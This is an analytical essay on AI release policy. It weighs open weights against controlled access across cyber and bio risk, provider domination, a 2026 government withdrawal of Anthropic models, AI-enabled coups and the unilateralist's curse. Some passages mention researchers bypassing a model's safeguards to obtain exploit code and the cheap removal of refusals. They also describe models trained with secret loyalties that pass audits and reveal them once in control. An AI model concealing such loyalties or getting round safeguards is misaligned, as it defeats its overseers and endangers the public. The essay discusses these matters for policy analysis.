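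None of the inputs was measured. Commey calls them illustrative and lists six things that someone would have to measure first, including how long attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attacks come from people who could carry them out only if the model were publicly released. Until then, the useful results are those that show which inputs change the ranking.

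The speed of sophisticated attackers matters less than the paper's title suggests. Controlled access wins 25.3% of the time when their speed is in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9% when it is in the fastest. Opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the time when such misuse is low and 38.2% when it is high. The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also matter, and research on hackers can't settle those assumptions.

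Safeguarded publication does well partly because Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That could be too high, because if one skilled person strips out the refusals and posts the altered copy, the safeguards deter nobody who finds it. The figure ranges from 30% to 85% across the 2,048 combinations but stays constant within each one, whereas in reality it would probably fall as altered copies spread.

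At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, a benefit or harm that continues forever counts for less than three years' worth, compared with twenty years' worth at 5%. A lower rate would therefore give more weight to each policy's lasting effects and less to a temporary delay. Commey kept the rate fixed in all 2,048 combinations, so we can't tell from his results how many of the defender-first window's wins depend on it.

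### When does publication help defenders?

Commey's rates put numbers on an older argument. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw privately, give it time to write a fix and then publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether AI researchers could rely on the same reasoning. They concluded that it depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, whether a fix exists and how easily the fix spreads.

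The last two points are unusually favourable to defenders in software, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight. A flaw in a type of door lock is harder to fix because somebody has to replace each lock. Someone may publish a way to make a virus more dangerous years before there is a vaccine, and research that helps people build nuclear weapons gives defenders almost no protection they can put in place. The norms of computer security therefore do not automatically apply to other fields, or even to every use of AI in computer security, since attackers can keep using a published model to find new flaws after each one is patched.

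Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because those who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use what they read but not to have discovered it themselves. Commey divides attackers into sophisticated and opportunistic, and this group fits neither category well. For example, a criminal gang might need more than three years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.3). Publication would add 0.74 for that gang after one year, nearly twice the figure for sophisticated attackers, and the gang could easily afford the roughly $1,200 it costs to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If there are many such gangs, Commey's equations understate the danger of publishing with safeguards.

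### Attack and defence in software

Even if a release improves the capabilities of attackers and defenders equally, it may give one side an advantage. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides put more effort into a conflict. For attacks that exploit software flaws, its simple models suggest that extra effort favours attackers at first, then defenders as effort keeps growing.

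Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, that attackers and defenders search it independently and equally well, and that attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders have not fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix everything they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix a tenth of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
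| 50% | 25 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 82 |

Better models help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes about detection tools. If defenders fix everything they find, better searching eventually protects them, because they find nearly everything attackers do, but it never protects them if they fix only a tenth of what they find. The hope that defenders will eventually win therefore depends on models that also help people write, test and install fixes.

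Defenders have other advantages besides patching. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, up from almost none of it eighteen months earlier. But the agency also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. A company with staff watching its network can use that weakness to catch attacks without having the model itself.

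Many organisations have no such staff. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that when an attempt costs little, attackers can profit from a few successes even if most attempts are caught. It predicts that they will turn to small and unusual systems that were not worth a human hacker's time. The people who run these systems are the defenders least likely to get into a selective programme or to use a free model if one is published. Both withholding and publishing could harm them unless someone else defends their systems.

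Some defenders think withholding has already hurt them. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter arguing that the order weakened American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Most of them were not volunteers like those in Commey's equations, but they had lost a tool they wanted and could pay for.

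### Attack and defence in biology

The argument for withholding is strongest in biology. In the July statement from Anthropic, Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccine development. He presented this as a worry to be settled by testing, not as an established fact.

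*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which also found that attackers had the advantage over defenders in four of the five respects it compared. For example, attackers can better tolerate failure because they can try again after a failed experiment, whereas a single pathogen that defenders miss could cause a global catastrophe. The defenders' one advantage was better access to money, laboratories and scientific knowledge, and RAND thought this advantage might not last.

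That advantage matters for a release decision because it changes the rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes for the model. The people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks mostly work for governments, universities and drug companies. A developer can identify them and give them supervised access without publishing the model, whereas a would-be bioterrorist has to work in secret. This resembles the case in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, and publication adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders. Software has many more defenders, and a developer would struggle to find and check them. The same developer could therefore have good reason to publish a model strong in hacking and withhold one equally strong in biology.

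But Amodei's argument also counts against a short defender-first window. If a defence takes five years on average (μ = 0.2) and attackers find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95, a one-year window succeeds 12% of the time and an endless one only 17%. If attackers instead need ten years on average (λ = 0.1), a one-year window still succeeds only 17% of the time, compared with 52% for a five-year window and 67% for an endless one. A year's head start achieves little in either case. Withholding a model for many years could help a good deal, but only if attackers have few other ways to get the capability, which a single developer cannot ensure if others publish comparable models.

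Withholding a model can still be worthwhile when the defence will never be ready in time. The formula counts only windows in which protection arrives first, but each year without an attack is also a benefit, particularly if an attack could kill millions of people. Commey's equations include this benefit in the assumed harm from misuse and the one-time loss from an irreversible release. Amodei would set both much higher for a model that could help start a pandemic. The equations can't be used to prove him wrong, because the harm from a catastrophe is one of their inputs. If that harm is large enough, controlled access is better than publication, however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

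The strongest reply to Amodei is that vaccines are only one kind of defence. In August 2026, RAND researchers proposed nine measures, some of which would interrupt an attack long before anyone needed a vaccine, by making the materials harder to get or by detecting suspicious activity. They also argue that preparation deters attacks, because a country that can contain an outbreak is a less attractive target. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports the lead author's view that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If that is right, governments can begin work on these measures before any developer has to decide whether to publish a model that crosses those thresholds. Most of the measures do not require access to the model, so keeping it closed would delay attackers without delaying that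 part of the defence.

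## Does closed release concentrate power, and does open release spread it?

A closed model can still be misused by those with access to it. They include the developer, staff who can reach the weights, approved customers and, indirectly, any government that can give the developer orders. An engineer at the company may be able to run the model without the filters that restrict paying customers. A company that refuses to help criminals break into computers could use the same model against a competitor, or a government could force the company to help monitor political opponents. Outsiders would probably not notice, because the developer holds the logs that would reveal the misuse.

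Closed release leaves dangerous abilities with fewer people. Whether that is safer depends on who those people are, what they could do and who could stop them.

### What the holder of a closed model controls

The provider of a hosted model sets the price, decides which requests to refuse, can keep records of what people send, and can withdraw the model. Anthropic used all four of these powers in June and July 2026 with Fable 5, then its strongest model for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also kept customers' data for 30 days, planned to charge many subscribers extra for the model after 7 July, and withdrew it for almost three weeks on government orders. The filters and records were meant to catch people trying to get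 round Anthropic's safeguards. Customers who disagreed with the company's decisions could complain or stop using the model.

A model provider has market power over companies that build products on its model. It can raise its prices once they depend on it, launch a competing product, or refuse to supply a rival. Power over citizens and other countries belongs mainly to governments, which can use a model for policing, spying or war and deny it to foreigners. People can't escape that power by ceasing to be customers. Competition between closed providers would help with prices, but it would do little about a government order that applies to all of them.

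### Is a benevolent provider still a master?

Suppose a provider charges fair prices, refuses only dangerous requests and never reads its customers' data without good cause. An argument by the philosopher Philip Pettit implies that its customers are still less free than they should be. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), which equates freedom with having no master.

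*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out Pettit's definition of domination. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if he never does. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. Pettit finds it absurd to define freedom as only the absence of interference, because this slave would then be free, and would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit recalls the American colonists' complaint that a parliament in London that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

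A hospital that runs its patient records through a hosted model is in a much milder version of this position. Its managers may hesitate to criticise the provider in public, and its security staff may avoid asking legitimate questions that could get the account banned. Unlike a slave, though, the hospital can leave. The degree of domination depends on how hard it is for the hospital to switch and on what the contract and the law allow the provider to do.

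Critics of Pettit reply that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. They argue that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the provider will cut the hospital off, the hospital can prepare for that and need not care who holds the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, a later entry with the same title, answers that finding a nicer master would reduce the risk, but republicans want to limit the master's arbitrary power or reduce other people's dependence on him. For AI, laws, contracts and rights of appeal can limit a provider's power, and the hospital depends on the provider less if it can run the model's weights on its own computers.

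The same argument can count against open weights. A gang that can break into the hospital whenever it likes, with little risk of arrest, has the power to interfere at will and with impunity. Republicans regard good laws as a source of freedom because they think that without criminal and civil law, people live at the mercy of whoever is stronger at the moment. A provider that monitors its users may protect the hospital from the gang but make the hospital dependent on the provider. Both relationships fit Pettit's definition, which gives no way to decide which is worse.

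### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of selected defenders. On 12 June the US government ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

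In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave that task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

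The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models, quick reports of significant ways round its safeguards, and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, and they may well make the models safer. Still, a company that has just lost its best product because of a government letter is badly placed to refuse the government's next request.

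Republican political theory has two tests for whether this power was arbitrary. Under the procedural test, power is arbitrary unless effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. The order did badly on this test because the government had not published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, and customers could not compare it with any known standard. Under the democratic test, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it share control of it. Americans could vote against the administration or press Congress to act, but a hospital in Lyon that had lost the same model could do neither.

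The government could answer that it had to act quickly, and that explaining the concern would have told attackers how to bypass the safeguards. These are good reasons to explain later, or in private to a court, but they don't justify giving no explanation. Anthropic itself accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which is much the same as what Pettit would ask for.

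Most customers probably suffered little, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and people could turn to its competitors. But switching to another American company gives less protection than it seems to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order three days later could not have taken them from the people who had already downloaded them. This would have protected customers against a mistaken order, but it would also have made a justified order useless.

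### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Losing a model for three weeks is a small harm compared with the one that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can overthrow a government alone. A coup needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check, and Davidson and his colleagues see three ways it could happen:

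- A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. The models would pass the army's security tests and reveal the loyalty only once they controlled weapons.
- A small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and build up its power until it could take over.

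The argument is about systems more capable than today's, and no current model could replace an army. The idea of a secret loyalty already has some support. Lamerton and Roger trained one into small models, and most black-box audits failed to detect it, though the loyalty showed up as biased conversation, which is much less serious than a military takeover.

Closed release matters most for the third route, because it gives a group sole use of a model. Publishing the weights would help if it let other people match the group's abilities. They could not match a stronger model that the company kept for itself, and the company might also have far more computing power. If AI systems speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable than it is now.

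Publication could make the first route easier. A ruler who already controls the police could download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and use it to track dissidents. A closed provider could refuse him access, unless he had power over it. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties. The last measure doesn't require publication, because a legislature, a court and a rival company could each have access to a model that isn't public.

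### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The case against wide access is as serious as the case against control by a few. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since inventions can't be undone. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

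Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a nuclear weapon could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the alternative history, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because physics students would have worked it out. Nor could governments have removed all the glass and batteries from the world. People with grudges, extortionists and curious people would have destroyed cities.

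Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very different motives. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people today) or a halving of the world economy for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

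If an open-weight model were a black ball of this kind, police would have to catch every would-be attacker before he acted. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software passing anything suspicious to an official. He calculated that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. He also warned that it could help despots crush rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views.

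This ought to trouble people who support open weights because they fear concentrated power. A government that watches everyone all the time has more power over them than any AI company has now, and a catastrophe caused by a freely available model might lead the public to demand such surveillance. Bostrom suggests a milder precaution for DNA synthesis, which is to let only a few closely monitored companies buy the machines and make DNA to order. A hosted AI model works in much the same way, because its provider monitors only the people who use that one dangerous tool.

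But the hypothesis is about technology in general, and can't show that any particular model is a black ball. It supports withholding a model only if there is some evidence that the model would let a great many people cause a catastrophe.

### A million holders or five

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people hold a model capable of causing a disaster, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in any given year. The chance that a particular holder causes no disaster that year is 0.999999, so the chance that none of the million causes one is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one disaster each year, even though almost every holder is harmless.

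Now suppose only five organisations hold the model, and each has a one-in-500 chance per year of using it to seize power permanently. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% a year. The table shows what happens when the million holders are less dangerous than in the first example.

| Who holds the model | Yearly chance for each holder | Chance of at least one disaster or seizure in a year | In ten years |
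|---|---|---|---|
| A million people | 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| A million people | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| A million people | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| A million people | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Five organisations | 1 in 500 | 1% | 9.5% |

The two dangers are equally likely at one in 100 million. Nobody knows the real figure for any model to within a factor of 100, and an error that large could turn a 1% yearly risk into 63%. The figure for the five organisations is no better known, because no coup of this kind has ever happened. The calculation also assumes the holders are independent, but one person could post instructions that make all the others more dangerous, or a good defence could make them all less dangerous.

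The table is also misleading if read as a choice between its rows, because after publication the five organisations would still have their copies of the model, their larger computers and anything they had not released. If publishing the weights halved each organisation's chance of seizing power, it would prevent a seizure about once every 200 years. If the million new holders caused a disaster once every 1,000 years, as in the fourth row, publication would then be worthwhile as long as a disaster was less than about five times as bad as a seizure. If they caused one a year on average, as in the first row, a seizure would have to be about 200 times as bad as a disaster to justify publication.

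A lasting seizure of power might be 200 times worse than a disaster caused by misuse, depending on the disaster. People can rebuild after an attack that kills 10,000, whereas a regime that no longer needs its subjects' cooperation could last for generations. But hardly anything could be 200 times worse than a pandemic on Bostrom's scale, which would kill a billion people. The risk of a lasting seizure of power is therefore a stronger argument for publishing a model that could help criminals attack companies than for publishing one that could help them start a pandemic.

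Withholding a model doesn't guarantee the last row either, because another developer may publish an equivalent a few months later.

### Do open weights really spread power?

The calculation was based on the assumption that publishing a model weakens the few who already have it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports this with the usual argument that open weights increase competition (as the signatories of the July letter also argued), let people in poorer countries adapt advanced models, and give more people a say in how to test and govern AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some evidence of wider participation, citing research showing that since 2023 both open-weight models and the organisations making them have grown faster in number than their closed counterparts.

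David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI leaves power where it was, because a few large companies still control the computing power, the data and the means of reaching customers. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of their main points, that even the most open release doesn't let ordinary people do AI research and development, since that takes a data centre. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that publishing a model's weights gives people a finished product but not the ability to make the next one.

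Running costs support the critics, because they are a bigger obstacle to people who want lasting independence from a provider than to people who want to carry out a single attack. Hyperstack's setup for Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour. At that rate, a gang could use the model for three days for less than $5,000, while a hospital that wanted it available all the time would pay about $560,000 a year.

Most downloads are of models much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of downloads. Small models can run on a good home computer and are useful for many things, but they give their users far less power than a frontier developer has. For the same reason, a million downloads do not mean that a million people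 could cause a disaster.

### Dependence on Chinese models

Open models also have dominant suppliers. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 942 million downloads, or 46% of the total. Lambert and Brand want more investment in open models, and download counts are a crude measure. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download to the count.

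Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, measure use more directly. Chinese models' share of the open-model text it handled rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months. The leaders on OpenRouter were DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, so even a large share doesn't give a developer a very firm hold on its users.

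*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to identify 157,446 scientific papers whose research involved a language model. Among papers that relied on a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then, 44.0% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen.

Much of this apparent shift from dependence on one American company to dependence on one Chinese company comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The second group used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, so most scientists outside China who chose a single model family did not choose a Chinese one.

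Depending on Qwen's published weights is also different from depending on a hosted service. Once a laboratory has downloaded a copy, Alibaba can't withdraw it, raise its price or see how the laboratory uses it. But Alibaba can still train the model to avoid certain subjects, and it might be able to give the model a hidden loyalty that nobody detects. It can also stop publishing new models. If it did, the laboratory could keep using its old copy, but within a year or so that copy would be far behind the best models.

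### Which powers open weights weaken

The critics are right about who can make advanced models, but open release still benefits users. Several companies can host the same published weights, so a customer who can't afford the hardware can switch hosts without changing models. No single host can then do what Anthropic did in June, whether by choice or under orders.

Lee and colleagues studied people who value this kind of control, the members of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for those who run models on their own machines. In discussions from March 2023 to January 2025, members said they wanted reliability, privacy, freedom from refusals and protection from companies that change or withdraw their services. They also complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models often worked better. These enthusiasts have unusual skill and patience. Commey notes that organisations that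 adopt open weights take over the work of running and maintaining them, and a small hospital would need to hire someone to do this. The hospital might then depend on a contractor instead of Anthropic, though a contractor is easier to replace.

Open weights do less to spread power over markets. They put pressure on the prices companies charge for access to models. But people still need chips to run the weights, so part of the money moves to chipmakers and cloud companies, including some of the largest companies in the world.

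Open release has mixed effects for governments. A country that stores a good open-weight model and has the computers to run it can keep using it if the United States or China cuts off access to newer models. It can't make the next model, but it can keep its hospitals and ministries working while it looks for another supplier. The government could also use its copy against its own citizens, and no foreign company could prevent this by refusing service. Whether citizens end up freer depends on their country's courts and elections.

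## Who has the right to decide on a release?

Whether a model should be released and who has the right to decide are separate questions. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help a patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it. A release decision is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it, which gives people who disagree a reason to accept the result. A legitimate decision can still be a mistake, and a company that risks other people's safety without the right to do so may still cause no harm.

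Release decisions often involve values with no common scale, such as the security of hospitals and independence from a few companies. Reasonable people will weigh these differently, so it matters more who decides than it would if the evidence made the best option clear to everyone.

At present the developer usually decides, because it owns the model. Ownership is a good reason to let a developer keep a model private, since people don't normally have to give away what they make. It is a weaker reason to let the developer publish a dangerous one. Similarly, a landowner may keep people off his land but may not store explosives on it if a school is next door. Even an unreleased model can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's prototype did when it broke into Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never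 releases.

### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Competence | Accountability | Conflict of interest | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best, but not the defences of everyone it might harm | To its owners, and to courts if somebody sues | Makes or loses money by the decision | Publication takes effect everywhere |
| A national government | Has secret intelligence and its own testers, though often too few | To voters and courts, if they can find out what it did | May want the model for spying, or favour friendly companies | Mostly its own territory and companies |
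| An international body | Could draw on experts from many countries | To member governments, and only through them to citizens | Members may protect their own companies | Wide, if the countries with the strongest developers join |
| The people exposed to the risk | Know what they stand to lose, but need help with technical evidence | Bear the consequences themselves | Some would gain from a release that harms others | Live everywhere, but share no institution |

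The problem with letting the developer decide is that its decision affects many people to whom it isn't accountable. If Moonshot publishes a model in Beijing, a hospital in Lyon may face new attacks, but the hospital's patients can't vote out Moonshot's directors.

Governments are more accountable, but they don't always have the staff or the independence to judge a model well. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models need special handling (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it also spies on foreign computers, so it may have its own uses for the models it assesses. The EU's evaluation unit has less of a conflict of interest, but it had only 36 staff in the week before its new powers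 began (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan, 2026).

An international body could in principle have authority in every country a published model reaches, but none does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models and no common safety standards for advanced AI.

The people exposed to the risk have the strongest moral claim to decide but the fewest ways to do so. They could decide through a citizens' assembly, whose randomly chosen members question experts and deliberate before voting. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework of "democracy levels" for handing decisions about AI to democratic processes. But an assembly usually takes months, and in mid-2026 a strong new open-weight model appeared almost every month. An assembly would therefore be better suited to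 deciding how much risk the public will accept, and for what benefits, than to judging each model.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, letting each decide alone would still lead to too many harmful releases, according to an argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

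Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. In general, with N developers who each err with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

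| Developers able to release | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |

Nine careful developers can't make up for a tenth who publishes a dangerous model, because anyone can then copy it. For ten developers to pose no more danger than one who errs 10% of the time, each of the ten would have to err only about 1% of the time.

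The unilateralist's curse is weaker when the harm is more obvious. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each agent's estimate of an action's value equals its true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of ten agents does so is 82%. That chance falls to 21% at a true value of −2 and to about 1% at −3. If developers' errors behave like this, the curse will mostly produce moderately harmful releases. But a 1% chance is still high if the harm is a pandemic, and developers may make larger errors about dangers that nobody has seen before.

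The calculation also assumes that developers make errors independently, but real developers use many of the same tests and read each other's results. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, the same as with one developer. The real chance is probably between 10% and 65%.

Developers have reached opposite decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and about five months later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which did almost as well on Anthropic's hacking tests. This fits the unilateralist's curse but doesn't prove that Z.ai made a mistake. Other developers had released strong models by then, so publishing GLM-5.3 may have added less risk than it would have in April.

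### Can developers lift the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action.

The simplest approach is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone releases a model. This may not be enough, because people often still disagree after a full discussion, and some evidence is dangerous to share. For example, a developer that has found a new way to misuse its model can't safely share the details with its competitors.

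A developer can also correct its own judgement. If it is alone in favouring publication, it is probably the most optimistic of the group, and should estimate the value of the release on that assumption. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever it estimates a value above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1, one standard deviation of the error, with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent, when agents who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from it. That is correct, but a company whose investors are waiting for a launch may not allow for its own fallibility.

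Under the last approach, a developer keeps its own opinion but defers to the group when it acts. The group could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or have each member imagine how a vote would go. In the example of ten developers, at least six would have to make the same mistake for a harmful release to win a majority. If their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 7,000 cases. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

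A veto creates the reverse of the curse that leads developers acting alone to make too many releases. If any of ten members of a body could block a beneficial release, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can stop a resolution that every other member supports. An international body that required unanimous consent would therefore approve too few releases.

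National laws don't remove the unilateralist's curse when a release affects other countries. If every developer obeys its own government, the country that judges a release most favourably is the one most likely to allow it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that he doubted restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere.

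### When deference is a mistake

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to them presumably opposed the leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* generalises this objection to deciding by majority vote. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority.

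Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss the Ellsberg case themselves, reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that a wider electorate, including people without access to the documents, might have supported Ellsberg. And even if acting alone has done more good than harm, this may be because people in the past were too deferential for other reasons.

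These replies are reasonable but ignore conflicts of interest, since the model assumes that everybody acts for the common good. Suppose eight of ten frontier developers sell access to closed models and a ninth wants to give its model away. A vote among the ten would let the eight decide whether to admit a free competitor. They could block a safe release, strengthen their own position, and sincerely describe this as caution. A vote could also stop a developer from publishing weights that would let outsiders discover a fault common to all ten companies' models.

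A developer has more reason to defer to others on whether to release a model when a mistaken release could cause enormous harm and those others have nothing to gain from refusing. Mistakenly releasing a translation model would do little harm, and holding a vote on it might not be worth the effort.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe an open release as "democratising" AI. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four different goals, which sometimes conflict:

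- **Use:** more people can use AI systems.
- **Development:** more people can help design and build them.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money they make.
- **Governance:** more people influence decisions about AI, including whether to release a model.

Anyone who could afford the hardware could run and adapt Kimi K3. Its release also spread profits to some extent, because other companies could earn money by hosting the model, although a tax on a closed model's revenue might spread them further. But the public had no say in the decision to release it. Moonshot made that decision, and no public vote or consultation could have changed it afterwards.

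Wide access and democratic control can therefore conflict. If a parliament or a citizens' assembly voted to keep a model closed, the decision would be more democratic than Moonshot's but would give people less access. A single company that disagreed with the vote could then publish an equivalent model, giving people access against their expressed wishes. A company can also keep its models closed when the public wants them open.

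Supporters of open weights can answer that access gives people a kind of control that voting doesn't. For example, a hospital with its own copy of the weights can keep using them without anyone's consent. This answer is good for decisions that mainly affect the hospital, but weak for the risk that someone else will use the same weights to attack it, because no individual can opt out of that risk.

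### Countries and people with little say

Most countries have no frontier developer. Kenya's health ministry, for example, had no part in either Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview or Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3. The ministry might well have preferred Z.ai's decision, since it could run GLM-5.3 on its own computers and adapt it to Swahili. But if criminals used the model against Kenyan hospitals, Kenya might have fewer specialists to deal with the attacks than the United States or China.

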